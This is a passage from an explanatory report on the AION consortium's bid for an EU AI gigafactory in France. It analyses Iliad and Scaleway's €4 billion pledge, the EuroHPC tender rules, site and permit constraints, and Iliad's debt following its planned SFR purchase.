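# Iliad and Scaleway's €4 billion pledge to the AION AI gigafactory bid

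## The AION bid and the EU programme it answers

AION is a consortium of eight French companies that wants European Union support for a very large artificial-intelligence data centre in France. Its members announced their joint bid on 20 May 2026. Scaleway, the cloud-computing company of the telecoms group Iliad, organised the press conference near the Élysée in Paris, Maddyness (2026) reported. The project is expected to cost about €10 billion. Iliad said it was ready to deploy €4 billion, notably through Scaleway, Crellin and Marchandon reported for Reuters.

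Nobody said exactly who would pay the other €6 billion. Benoît Gaillochet, who runs European infrastructure investment at the firm Ardian, came closest. He expected money from private investors, including Ardian, from bank loans and from the EU, but gave no amounts. The members' joint statement, which EDF and Scaleway (2026) both published, quotes an executive from each company but gives no sums in euros. The €6 billion is itself approximate, because it is the €4 billion pledge subtracted from a round estimate of €10 billion. ChannelNews, in *Scaleway embarque Ardian, Orange, EDF, Capgemini, Artefact et Bull dans son projet*, put the investment at more than €10 billion, which would make the gap larger.

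### The eight members

Iliad, founded by the entrepreneur Xavier Niel, owns the French phone and internet operator Free. Iliad ranks fifth among Europe's telecoms operators, according to Adnkronos' *Scaleway lancia in Svezia primo supercomputer IA fuori da Francia* (2026). Its cloud and AI arm, Scaleway, rents out computing power to other businesses. Because Scaleway belongs to Iliad, AION's eight named members represent seven separate groups.

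The other six joined a consortium that Iliad and Scaleway already had, as BeBeez's *Ardian, Orange, EDF, Bull join Scaleway/Iliad’s gigafactory consortium* (2026) noted:

- Ardian is an investment firm with experience of owning infrastructure.
- Artefact is a consultancy that helps companies put data and AI to use.
- Bull builds supercomputers and offers AION a mostly European supply chain for its equipment.
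- Capgemini is an IT services company whose trade is making large systems work together.
- EDF is the French electricity company. In 2025 it said it was opening tenders for old industrial sites of its own that already have grid connections, so that data-centre operators could get power sooner.
- Orange is a telecoms operator with its own cloud business, and a competitor of Iliad's in France.

Gaillochet said Ardian was teaming up with Iliad and Orange to "join and steer" AION, which suggests that these three have more influence than the other participants. The joint statement does not rank the participants.

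The statement lists 19 supporters with looser ties to the bid than the eight, including the bank Crédit Agricole, the AI company Hugging Face and the network-equipment maker Nokia. Supporters are not bound to AION alone. Nokia has also formed a Nordic and Baltic consortium with the Swedish operator Telia, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. El Derecho lists the software company Multiverse Computing, another AION supporter, as a member of the Spanish bid.

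### What an AI gigafactory is, and how one raises money

"AI gigafactory" is the EU's term. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers together, runs the gigafactory tender. The current definition, in its *Tender Specifications* (2026), is a facility that can handle very large AI models at every stage, from development to large-scale inference (answering users' requests).

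To meet the definition, a medium-sized gigafactory also needs computing power equal to at least 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a large one needs the equivalent of 100,000. The H100 is only a unit of measurement, since EuroHPC JU wants bidders to install the newest chips on the market. It rates JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful of Europe's existing publicly backed "AI factories", at around 24,000 H100s. A consortium may start smaller and expand later, and it may spread one gigafactory over several sites, as AION intends to do in France.

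Lot 1 of the tender is for up to four medium-sized projects, and Lot 2 is for up to three large ones. In both lots, companies build and operate the site, and public bodies buy time on its computers.

Most of the spending comes before the site opens. This one-time capital cost covers land, buildings, a power connection, cooling, networks and, above all, chips. The running cost is what the owners spend each year afterwards, mainly on electricity, staff and maintenance. The €10 billion for AION appears to be a capital cost, because the companies and the press present it as the price of the data centre and give no period of operation.

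A project can fund its capital cost with equity or debt. Equity is money from owners, who take the profits and bear the losses first. Debt is money from lenders, who are owed repayment whether or not the project does well. In an invented example, a data centre costs €10 billion, funded by €3 billion of equity and €7 billion of debt, but turns out to be worth only €8 billion. The lenders can still recover their €7 billion, while the owners are left with €1 billion of their €3 billion. A bank will therefore want the project to have a good deal of equity, and some evidence that customers will come.

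An anchor customer supplies that evidence by committing early to a large order, so the owners can show lenders a contract and not just a forecast. The EU has chosen to play this role. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public money as an anchor order meant to unlock more than €20 billion in private investment across the EU.

Under the tender, the winning consortium has up to 18 months after signing its first contract to get the site ready. Public payments begin only when the site is ready to operate, and they continue for five years. The consortium has to finance construction itself and also bear the running costs. The public order can therefore help AION to borrow, but it does not pay suppliers during construction. In May, Gaillochet listed EU money alongside investors and banks as a source of funding, but in the tender that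 followed ten weeks later it looks much more like revenue.

### From the 2025 announcement to the 2026 tender

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactory plan in February 2025, a few weeks after Donald Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion programme of American AI data centres. According to LeMagIT's *Gigafactories IA en Europe*, the Commission wanted four or five gigafactories and spoke of €20 billion in financing. Crellin and Marchandon instead date the €20 billion fund to December 2025. They may have been thinking of a memorandum on gigafactories, mentioned in Awesome Capital's *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025), that the Commission signed on 4 December with the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender.

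In 2025 the Commission asked who might be interested in AI gigafactories, without yet offering any contracts. Scaleway launched AION that June to prepare a French candidacy. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that it had expected four or five participants and heard from 77 projects covering 60 locations, as ECO reported in *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*. In December 2025 she put the combined value of the proposals at more than €230 billion over three to five years. These sums were indicative and the companies had promised nothing, so they are weak evidence of how much anyone would invest.

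Virkkunen also said in December that the formal call would open in early 2026. On 16 January 2026, the Council of the EU amended EuroHPC JU's founding regulation to give the joint undertaking the power to support gigafactories. But the call had still not opened when AION's members met the press in May, and ChannelNews remarked that Brussels was slow to act.

EuroHPC JU finally published the tender, for up to seven gigafactories, on 30 July 2026. Eighteen member states, including France, had signed an agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. In 2025, €20 billion was the size of the EU's financing plan. In the July call, it is the private investment that the Commission hopes to attract on top of at most €10 billion in public money, half from the EU and half from member states. This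 change affects how to read the May reports, which compared AION's cost with "half of the EU's new fund".

The deadline for bids has since moved three times.

| When the deadline was set | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| October 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| 5 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |
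| End of November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The first postponement came after EuroHPC JU had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is not very telling on its own, because three weeks still remained and bidders for contracts of this size rarely file early.

The later extension of Lot 1 was meant to give member states time to finish their national budget procedures and commit their share of the money, according to a 5 November notice in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable and gave much the same explanation, adding that parliaments had decisions to take, as Diário de Notícias reported in *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. El Derecho reported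 at the end of November that Lot 2 was extended by some weeks because bidders needed more time to prepare their proposals.

Some of the companies may have doubts as well. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet's interviews, reports that three participants in the process described a turn from enthusiasm to scepticism about the business model. Their main worry was that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The three are anonymous and nothing connects them to AION, but the worry would apply to any bidder that needs private as well as public customers.

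The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027, and construction is due to start the same year. That looks tight for Lot 1, which accepts bids until 4 February. TelecomTV puts the awards in the first half of 2027. If a consortium signed its contract in June 2027 and used its full 18 months, its site would open in December 2028. When the call opened, the target was mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

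### Whether AION has submitted a bid

Several reports in May 2026 wrongly said that AION had already applied, although the tender opened more than two months later. ServerNews' *Французский консорциум AION подал заявку на строительство ИИ-гигафабрики в Европе* makes the claim in its headline and credits it to the trade publication Investment Monitor. The members had announced only an intention to bid. Crellin and Marchandon wrote that AION "will seek" EU funding, and Maddyness wrote that it "aims to submit" a bid. The joint statement's wording about launching an ambitious bid for France probably caused the confusion.

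On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the tender to new submission links and told bidders that it would disregard everything already in the system, including finished bids, so anyone who had applied earlier in the autumn had to apply again.

AION's members do not appear to have said publicly which lot they are aiming for, but the evidence suggests Lot 1. Agence Europe lists France among the countries taking part in that lot. The French government has also promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from the chosen project in France, which matches the national contribution a Lot 1 project needs for its first phase. Lot 2 requires €200 million. The government said in July that it would look for partner countries to add to its commitment, so a larger joint bid is possible, but no such partnership is publicly known.

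Lot 1 requires a finished medium-sized site to have at least 120 megawatts of power capacity, but the tender sets no maximum. AION can therefore bid in Lot 1 even though it hopes to reach a gigawatt eventually. A consortium can build far beyond the minimum, but the EU's contribution will not grow to match.

In mid-November TelecomTV still listed Orange and Iliad, through AION, among the telecoms companies involved in bids. No report of a filing had appeared by early December 2026. If AION is a Lot 1 candidate, it has until 4 February 2027 to submit a bid.

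## What €10 billion would build, and where

AION has had two published designs, a year apart, and the €10 billion belongs only to the second.

Scaleway described the first plan when it launched AION in June 2025. It would have several clusters of next-generation chips, with 200 megawatts (MW) of capacity and the computing power of more than 288,000 Nvidia H100s. Scaleway gave no price. It said the expertise of OpCore, Iliad's data-centre joint venture, would make it possible to host the equipment in France.

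The eight members presented the second design in May 2026 but had yet to settle the details. The gigafactory would start at 100 MW and eventually reach 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, according to Maddyness' *Iliad brings Orange, EDF, Hugging Face, Kyutai, Quandela and Artefact together* (2026). LeMagIT also gave a budget of about €10 billion for 1 GW, while ChannelNews gave a higher estimate for more than 1 GW.

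| | June 2025 design | May 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 200 MW | 100 MW at first, 1 GW eventually |
| Computing power | More than 288,000 H100s | No figure given |
| Cost | No figure given | About €10 billion |
| Location | France, possibly with OpCore as host | Several sites in France |

The first phase is now half the size of the original project, but the final aim is five times as large. The EU's early plans may explain the larger aim. According to LeMagIT, each gigafactory was originally meant to have at least 1 GW, which would have made the original project's 200 MW look small. The July 2026 tender required much less.

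The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn for one of the EU's five planned AI* mixed the two designs. It covered the May 2026 announcement and credited Bloomberg, but described a single 200 MW facility with the computing power of 288,000 H100s, costing roughly $10 billion. Those technical figures probably came from Scaleway's older announcement, because the article also repeats that announcement's list of partners and a quotation from it. It also called the whole sum AION's "capital commitment", although Iliad's €4 billion was the only amount any member had offered. ServerNews, which also relied on Bloomberg, reported a first phase of 100 MW and a cost of at least €10 billion ($11.6 billion).

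### The cost per megawatt

€10 billion works out to €10 million per MW for a 1 GW site, or €50 million per MW for the 200 MW in the 2025 design. The size of the gap suggests that the two figures cover different things. A data centre's owner can provide just the building, power and cooling and leave customers to bring their own chips, or can buy the chips too, which costs far more.

The lower figure closely matches that of a planned project in France. LeMagIT reported that Verne, a data-centre company backed by Ardian, plans a 500 MW campus near Paris for €5 billion, which is also €10 million per MW. The report does not say whether the price includes chips, so the match proves little by itself.

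The tender gives a better test, because its rules require a gigafactory to include the chips. EuroHPC JU estimates that developing, deploying and operating one gigafactory will take at least €4–5 billion. A full-size site needs at least 120 MW in Lot 1 and 150 MW in Lot 2. Dividing the cost by these capacities gives between €27 million and €42 million per MW. This range is only a rough guide. EuroHPC JU's estimate includes running costs, which AION's €10 billion probably leaves out, but it is also a minimum.

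| Project | Cost | Power | Cost per MW | What €10 billion would buy at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AION, May 2026 design | €10 billion | 1,000 MW | €10 million | 1,000 MW |
| Verne's campus near Paris | €5 billion | 500 MW | €10 million | 1,000 MW |
| Minimum gigafactory in the tender | €4–5 billion | 120–150 MW | €27–42 million | 240–375 MW |
| AION, June 2025 design, if it cost €10 billion | €10 billion | 200 MW | €50 million | 200 MW |

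A second estimate uses the cost of the chips. The EU will contribute at most 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and at most €500 million to a Lot 1 project over its two phases. A consortium would therefore have to spend at least €2.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €500 million. If it spent that amount on the minimum of 75,000 H100 equivalents, each would cost about €39,000. At that price, the 288,000 in Scaleway's design would cost about €11.3 billion, before any spending on buildings.

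This figure could well be too high, because the EU's ceiling is a budget decision rather than a supplier's quote, and the same computing power tends to get cheaper with each generation of chips. But EuroHPC JU tells bidders to assume the maximum EU contribution when planning their second phase, so it presumably considers equipment spending on this scale realistic.

By both calculations, €10 billion would pay for something close to the 2025 design, chips included, perhaps a little less or somewhat more, but not for a gigawatt. The Next Web's combination of 200 MW and $10 billion is mistaken, but it is more plausible as the price of a finished gigafactory than the combination in the other reports.

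The most likely explanation is that the €10 billion for 1 GW excludes most of the chips. At the tender's rate, a fully equipped gigawatt would cost €27–42 billion. Others would then have to add €23–38 billion to Iliad's €4 billion, rather than the €6 billion that the May reports imply. Some of that money could come from customers who install their own equipment.

AION could also divide the €10 billion between the two kinds of spending. At the tender's rate, a first phase of 100 MW with chips would cost €2.7–4.2 billion. The remaining €5.8–7.3 billion could pay for another 580–730 MW of buildings, power and cooling at €10 million per MW. This split is only an illustration, since the members have published no breakdown.

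AION's members have not chosen the chips either. Thomas Reynaud, Iliad's chief executive, promised the best available processors but ruled out an exclusive supplier, LeMagIT reported. According to ServerNews, AION could buy from Nvidia, AMD or others as its needs develop. Any total for the equipment is approximate until the members decide.

### How much of the gigawatt the tender would reward

AION could win with far less than a gigawatt. Scaleway's 2025 figures work out at 1,440 H100 equivalents per MW. If the new design matches that density, its first 100 MW would hold about 144,000 H100 equivalents. That is nearly twice the 75,000 that a Lot 1 project must eventually reach, and more than the 100,000 at which a Lot 1 bid stops earning points for size.

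Power may be a bigger constraint than chips. Lot 1 of the tender requires at least 120 MW of "IT load", the power available to the computing equipment. EuroHPC JU expects 85–90% of a site's grid capacity to reach that equipment, with cooling and other systems using the rest. A site would therefore need a grid connection of roughly 133–141 MW. If AION's 100 MW refers to the grid connection, only 85–90 MW would be left for computing.

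A bidder may propose a lower IT load if it can justify the figure. Newer chips might justify it, since they do more computing per megawatt. Otherwise AION would have to commit to expanding somewhat beyond its first phase.

Either way, most of the planned gigawatt would earn AION no extra points for size and no extra EU money, so demand from private customers would have to justify building it. Lenders and investors would therefore have good reason to assess the first 100–150 MW separately from the rest, because the EU's order would support only that first part.

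### Several sites, but one has to be large

AION would combine several data centres in France rather than put everything on one campus. They would include some of Orange's data centres, Verne's facilities and probably OpCore's future site at Montereau. LeMagIT contrasts this plan with Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in the United States, which it expects to reach 3.3 GW in 2027.

Montereau is in Seine-et-Marne, the department south-east of Paris. LeMagIT's "probably" matters because the members had not published a list of sites. The joint statement on EDF's website names OpCore and Verne among the partners AION can draw on, which is consistent with LeMagIT's account. If OpCore's budget for Montereau counts towards Iliad's €4 billion, the choice of site also affects how much of the pledge is new money.

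Using several sites lets each partner in the group contribute buildings or projects it already has, and no single place has to supply a gigawatt of electricity. But training a very large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which works best when they are close together.

The EU allows projects with several sites, even in different countries, as ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reported. But the tender specifications require one of the sites to be a full-size gigafactory in its own right. For a Lot 1 project within a single country, that means 75,000 H100 equivalents at one site by the end of the second phase. AION cannot reach the threshold by combining 25,000 at Orange, 25,000 at Montereau and 25,000 at Verne.

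The specifications for Lot 2 contradict themselves. The section describing the two lots requires 75,000 at one site and 100,000 across all sites, but the section on scoring requires at least 100,000 at one site. A Lot 2 bidder would be wise to plan for the stricter requirement. The contradiction matters less to AION if, as seems likely, it bids in Lot 1.

A project with several sites must also have one governance structure and one business model, and work as a single technical system. Its bid must explain why the sites are separate. The evaluators will mark the project as a whole on its technical quality, impact and finances.

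The EU, however, will buy computing time only from the largest site in a single-country project. When scoring size, evaluators will count only the sites from which public bodies are buying. Smaller sites could make AION more resilient or serve other customers, but they would bring in no EU revenue and probably no points for size.

AION's partners therefore have to agree on a main site. Its owner would host the part of the project backed by an EU order. The owners of the other sites would depend more on private demand, unless the partners agreed to share the income. LeMagIT's list does not show which of the three possible hosts would have the main site.

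### Permits and the 18-month limit

The choice also depends on how quickly each site could open. *Deux ans et demi pour autoriser un data center IA en France* (Lellouche, 2026) reports a complaint by Iliad's chief executive that authorising an AI data centre in France takes two and a half years. According to the article's summary, administrative procedures delay the start of construction by two years or more. Iliad wants faster procedures, so it has a reason to stress the slow cases, but it also has direct experience of building data centres in France.

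A permit that takes 30 months cannot fit within the tender's 18-month limit. Mittelstandcafe (2026), relaying EuroHPC JU's announcement, counts the 18 months from the selection of the winners, but under the tender specifications they start a little later, when the winners sign their first contract.

In the earlier example, the contract is signed in June 2027 and the site is due in December 2028. If construction takes a year, work would have to start by December 2027. With a wait of two and a half years, AION would have needed to apply by June 2025, the month Scaleway launched the consortium. A two-year wait would move that deadline to December 2025, five months before the eight members presented their plan. A site that had not started the process by late 2026 would almost certainly be too late for the first phase.

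Using an existing data centre would avoid much of this problem, and the first phase is small enough to make that realistic. Lot 1 requires only 25,000 H100 equivalents at the start, for which EuroHPC JU suggests 15–30 MW of power. In its conversion table, one Nvidia GB300 chip in a 72-chip rack equals 4.55 H100s, so about 5,500 chips in 77 racks would be enough. The building would still need the right power supply and liquid cooling for such dense equipment, so not every Orange or Iliad data centre would be suitable.

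The second phase is harder. The consortium has up to 12 months to complete its expansion once new EU funds are available and the phase formally begins. EuroHPC JU expects those funds to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. AION would need permits and a grid connection for the full-size site well before then, while the EU's second order was still uncertain.

The EU can buy from one site in the first phase and another in the second, if the bid justifies the move and the second site reaches full size. AION could therefore open in an existing data centre while it obtained permits for a new campus and built it. Montereau might suit the second phase if its permits are far enough advanced. Verne expects the first 200 MW or more of its own campus by 2030, according to LeMagIT. That is too late for the first phase, which has to open around the end of 2028, but might fit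 the second.

AION can submit its bid before it has every permit. EuroHPC JU asks for evidence that approvals are complete or in progress, and for documents showing that the bidder controls the land or is negotiating for it exclusively. Evaluators will score the location out of eight for land, permits, ground conditions and natural hazards, and a bid that scores below five fails. They will score the power supply separately, with the same scale and minimum, and want to see grid connection agreements.

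If AION bids in Lot 1, it will have to name its main site and document its claim to the land by the February deadline. The public may learn the location later, because EuroHPC JU keeps the bids confidential.

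## Iliad's €4 billion pledge

In the members' joint statement of May 2026, which EDF published, Thomas Reynaud said only that Iliad "intends to contribute fully to the project". The €4 billion figure comes from press reports, so their wording, which varies, is the best evidence of what Iliad promised.

### What Iliad promised

Crellin and Marchandon wrote that Iliad was "ready to deploy" €4 billion, notably through Scaleway, while Maddyness wrote that the group was prepared to commit "an envelope" of that size. LeMagIT added that the commitment was conditional on the European Commission selecting the French bid.

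No other report states this condition explicitly, but it is plausible because without the EU's order, the project would lose its anchor customer and much of its appeal to lenders. The condition means that Iliad does not have to spend anything on AION until the EU chooses the winners in 2027, and owes nothing if the bid fails.

Some outlets used weaker wording. Boursorama's *Un consortium français veut financer un vaste centre de données* says Iliad is ready to invest "up to" €4 billion, though this may just be loose paraphrase, since the article otherwise follows the Reuters story closely. ICTbusiness' *French Consortium to Bid for EU Funds for AI Gigafactory*, relying on another outlet, reports Reynaud as saying that Iliad could earmark as much as €4 billion. Iliad could keep a promise of "up to €4 billion" by spending €1 billion, so it is safer to treat the figure as the most that AION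 can expect from Iliad.

There is little information about what the money would buy. According to NEI Magazine, Scaleway would invest up to €4 billion in clusters of AI chips, but the article cites no source. If this is right, Iliad could equip a whole Lot 1 gigafactory, which requires 75,000 H100 equivalents. At the earlier estimate of €39,000 each, €4 billion would buy around 103,000. The other €6 billion could then go mostly to buildings, power and cooling.

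### Why the pledge is not yet a stake

Calling Iliad's €4 billion pledge a "stake" is imprecise, because AION's members have not announced a project company in which Iliad could hold shares. They also have not published a schedule for the money or said how much of it would be equity and how much debt.

Even if Iliad pays 40% of a €10 billion project, it will not necessarily own 40%. Suppose the members set up a company with €3 billion of equity and €7 billion of debt. If Iliad provided €1.5 billion of the equity and lent the company another €2.5 billion, it would own half the company. If it provided all the equity and lent €1 billion, it would own all of it. Scaleway could also spend the €4 billion on chips, retain ownership of them and rent space for them in its partners' buildings. Iliad would then have no shares in the company that owned the buildings.

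The arrangement would also determine what Iliad could lose if customers do not come. Owning chips would be riskier in one respect than owning shares in the buildings, because AI chips lose value quickly when faster ones appear, while a building with a large power connection keeps its value longer.

### Whether the money is new

Iliad had announced large sums for AI infrastructure before AION's launch, mostly through its data-centre company, OpCore. In December 2024 the French infrastructure investor InfraVia entered exclusive talks to buy half of OpCore, in a deal valuing the whole business at €860 million including debt, according to Bloomberg's *Xavier Niel’s Iliad in Talks Over €860 Million Data-Center Unit Deal*. The two companies planned to invest €2.5 billion over ten years, a figure that Reynaud said included borrowing and acquisitions.

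In February 2025, just before an AI summit in Paris, Iliad announced that it would invest €3 billion in AI infrastructure. Reuters' *Iliad to invest $3.1 billion to boost AI infrastructure in Europe* (2025) reported that the money would go through OpCore, which hoped to add several hundred megawatts in the short term and eventually reach several gigawatts. Capacity Media's *Iliad Group commits €3bn in European AI infrastructure push* explained that €2.5 billion of this was OpCore's investment with InfraVia. The amount and the partner are the same as in December, so the €2.5 billion had almost certainly been announced already.

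If Iliad and InfraVia split the cost of OpCore's plan equally, Iliad would pay at most €1.25 billion. Including the €500 million that was not OpCore's, Iliad would contribute at most €1.75 billion of its own money to the €3 billion announced, and less if OpCore borrows.

OpCore announced in late 2025 that it had entered exclusive negotiations with EDF to build a data centre of several hundred megawatts at Montereau, on the site of a coal-fired power station that closed in 2004. OpCore would invest about €4 billion in this single site, 1.6 times the total in the ten-year plan its owners had announced a year earlier. The first part would open in 2027.

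By August 2026 Iliad said it had secured land and electricity for two AI data centres in France, the main one at Montereau. *Data centers IA* (Musset, 2026) reports that the Montereau site covers about 20 hectares and has a grid connection of up to 700 MW. But if the wait for permits there is similar to the two and a half years Iliad has complained of, the site will not open in 2027, and OpCore will do much of its spending there in the same years as AION.

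| Announced | Sum | Who would invest | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | €2.5 billion over ten years | OpCore's two owners, with debt | Expanding OpCore in Europe |
| February 2025 | €3 billion | Iliad, including OpCore's €2.5 billion | Data centres and AI chips |
| Late 2025 | About €4 billion | OpCore | Montereau data centre |
| May 2026 | €4 billion | Iliad, notably through Scaleway | AION |

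The last two sums are the same size, and Montereau is one of AION's likely sites, so Iliad might have been offering AION an investment it had already announced. But no source shows that the two sums overlap. The Montereau announcement does not mention AION, which Scaleway had launched some months earlier, and AION's joint statement does not mention Montereau or its budget.

Most of the pledged money is probably separate from the spending on Montereau. Scaleway is reportedly the main channel for the pledge, while OpCore is paying for Montereau. OpCore also planned to build there whether or not the EU chose AION, whereas the pledge depends on that choice.

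The cost of Montereau is also too low to include many chips. €4 billion is about €5.7 million per megawatt if the site uses its full 700 MW connection, or about €13 million at 300 MW. Both figures are far below the €27–42 million per megawatt that the EU's tender implies for a gigafactory with chips. OpCore might therefore be paying for the building and Scaleway for the chips. In that case the two €4 billion sums would be separate even if AION used Montereau.

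The pledge may still overlap with the Montereau budget, because the phrase "notably through Scaleway" allows for money from other parts of the group. But Iliad owns only half of OpCore, so its share of that budget is at most about €2 billion, or half of the pledge. The overlap could be larger only if Iliad counted InfraVia's money and OpCore's borrowing as its own contribution, roughly as it did in February 2025.

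### Iliad's cash and debt

Iliad's telecoms business is large and profitable. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of €7.98 billion and EBITDAaL of €3.19 billion, a margin of 40.0%, according to its results of 17 November (Iliad, 2026). EBITDAaL is operating profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, but after lease costs.

Iliad cannot freely spend its profit on this measure, because it still has to pay for its networks, interest and tax. The cash left after those payments, which Iliad calls equity free cash flow (EFCF), is a better guide to what it can spend. EFCF came to €1.27 billion over the nine months, up 42% on a year earlier, partly because Iliad paid less for radio frequencies.

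Iliad's full-year target is more than €1 billion. The group had passed that by September but did not raise the target, perhaps because it expects heavy payments in the fourth quarter or is being cautious. Extrapolating the nine-month figure to a full year would give €1.7 billion, which looks too optimistic, so the calculations below use €1 billion.

If Iliad paid the €4 billion evenly over five years, it would spend €800 million a year, or 80% of its free cash flow. Over ten years, it would spend €400 million a year, or 40%. The burden would be smaller if some of the pledge replaced investment Iliad would have made anyway, because free cash flow is what remains after current investment. But Iliad also needs this cash to reduce its debts and pay its shareholders. A ten-year schedule looks manageable, but a five-year one would leave little for anything else.

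Iliad could instead borrow the money. At the end of September its net debt was 2.1 times its yearly EBITDAaL, down from 3.2 times in 2022. Scaling up the nine-month result gives yearly EBITDAaL of about €4.25 billion, which implies net debt of about €8.9 billion. Quartr's *Iliad S.A (ILIAD) Q1 2026 earnings summary* gives a similar figure of €8.96 billion for the end of March. Borrowing another €4 billion would raise the ratio to about 3.0, close to its 2023 level.

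Lenders would probably be willing to lend Iliad the money. In July 2026 the group sold €650 million of bonds, maturing in a little over five years, at an interest rate of 4.125% (Iliad, 2026). Investors ordered more than €2 billion, so the group borrowed more than planned and at a lower rate. At 4.125%, €4 billion would cost €165 million a year in interest, about a sixth of the free cash flow target. Iliad might have to pay a higher rate on such a large sum, particularly if lenders thought AI computing was riskier than phone subscriptions.

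The pledge alone is large but within Iliad's means. However, the group has already found another use for its borrowing capacity.

### The purchase of SFR

On 6 June 2026, less than three weeks after AION's launch, Iliad, Bouygues Telecom and Orange signed a memorandum of understanding to buy most of the French operator SFR from Altice France. The price is €20.35 billion including debt, according to Bouygues' *Signing of a Memorandum of Understanding for the acquisition of SFR* (2026). The buyers would divide SFR's customers, radio frequencies and some of its other assets among themselves, and jointly own the rest for at least 30 months.

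| Buyer | Share of price | Approximate cost | Share of SFR's revenue | Share of SFR's EBITDAaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouygues Telecom | 42% | €8.5 billion | 52% | 42% |
| Iliad | 31% | €6.2 billion | 27% | 33% |
| Orange | 27% | €5.5 billion | 21% | 24% |

Two of the three companies that Gaillochet described as steering AION, Iliad and Orange, will therefore be paying for SFR at the same time.

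The purchase is not certain. The buyers expected to sign the final contract in the second half of 2026 and to complete the deal in the second half of 2027, if regulators approve. In July the European Commission referred Iliad's part of the deal to the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, for review, according to the authority's *Telecoms*. If the deal collapses, Iliad will be able to borrow more for AION, but it could owe up to €650 million in break-up fees, depending on who ends the deal, when and why.

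Iliad intends to borrow its whole share. Its banks have agreed to lend €6.5 billion, as a €4 billion term loan and a €2.5 billion bridge loan, according to Gide (2026), the law firm that advised them. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that a company expects to replace, often by selling bonds. Iliad (2026) announced in June that the banks had offered almost six times what it needed.

The same announcement put the group's newly secured financing at nearly €10 billion, but little of this is extra money that could go to AION. €6.5 billion is for SFR, and the other €3.5 billion mostly replaces older facilities. According to Bredin Prat (2026), Iliad's law firm on the deal, Iliad increased a credit line from €2 billion to €3 billion and extended it to 2031, but cut a €1 billion loan to €500 million. Apart from the SFR loans, its bank facilities grew by only €500 million.

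SFR will also cost Iliad more than the purchase price. The group expects to spend about €1.4 billion on integrating its new customers and achieving savings, according to Iliad's *SFR Transaction* (2026), a presentation to investors. It may also owe Altice up to €200 million, depending on conditions in the deal. Including the €6.2 billion price, the total could reach €7.8 billion, which is €1.3 billion more than the banks are lending for the purchase. Iliad would probably have to find much of the difference from its cash flow, just when AION needed money for construction.

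In the same presentation, Iliad argued that the purchase would free up capacity to invest in cloud computing and AI. It expects the new business to add €900 million a year to its operating free cash flow, the cash left after investment but before costs such as interest and tax. However, more than €500 million of this depends on savings that Iliad expects to achieve in full only in the fifth year, around 2032 if the deal closes in late 2027. The argument is reasonable for AION's later expansion, but not for a first phase that has to open around the end of 2028.

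#### What SFR and AION would do to Iliad's debt

Iliad expects its debt to be 3.0 times EBITDAaL after the purchase, before any savings. A simple calculation gives the same result. One-third of SFR's €2.6 billion of EBITDAaL would raise Iliad's yearly figure to about €5.1 billion, and its debt would rise to about €15.1 billion. The table adds the AION pledge, assuming that Iliad borrowed all of it at once and that AION had no earnings yet.

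| | Net debt | Yearly EBITDAaL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad in September 2026 | €8.9 billion | €4.25 billion | 2.1 |
| With AION only | €12.9 billion | €4.25 billion | 3.0 |
| With SFR only | €15.1 billion | €5.1 billion | 3.0 |
| With SFR and AION | €19.1 billion | €5.1 billion | 3.7 |

A ratio of 3.7 would be well above Iliad's 3.2 in 2022. Iliad has told investors that a ratio of 3.0 after the SFR deal fits its debt policy, so it would struggle to say the same of 3.7.

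The parent company, iliad Holding, has less room to borrow because it has debts of its own. Its ratio was 3.0 in September, and Iliad expects 3.7 after the SFR deal. Borrowing another €4 billion would raise it to about 4.5. Teleborsa's *Iliad, Fitch alza il rating a "BB+" con outlook stabile* (2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch describes an internal limit of 4.0 for the holding company, not counting acquisitions. AION is a construction project, so it would not obviously qualify for that exception.

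#### What the rating agencies said

All three main agencies raised Iliad's ratings in 2026 despite the SFR deal. In June Moody's moved iliad Holding from Ba3 to Ba2 and the bonds of its subsidiary iliad SA from Ba2 to Ba1. In its account of the decision, Iliad mentioned growth, better cash generation and the expected benefits of buying SFR. Fitch raised its rating from BB to BB+ the same month. Ba1 and BB+ are each one step below investment grade, the level at which many more investors are willing to lend. Iliad noted S&P's upgrade in its November results.

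Fitch expects the holding company's debt to rise temporarily above 3.8 times EBITDA after the purchase, then fall to 3.7 within two years of completion. That would be in late 2029 if the deal closes on time. Fitch uses its own definitions, so its ratios are not fully comparable with Iliad's. Even so, a gap of 0.1 equals only about €500 million of debt for a group earning around €5 billion a year. If Iliad borrowed much more than that for AION in the next three years, it could put the new rating at risk, unless Fitch has already allowed for such spending.

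Fitch announced its upgrade five weeks after the press reported Iliad's pledge. The reasons in Teleborsa's summary are about cash flow and SFR, not AI. One likely explanation is that the pledge was still too conditional to affect the forecast.

#### How Iliad could still pay

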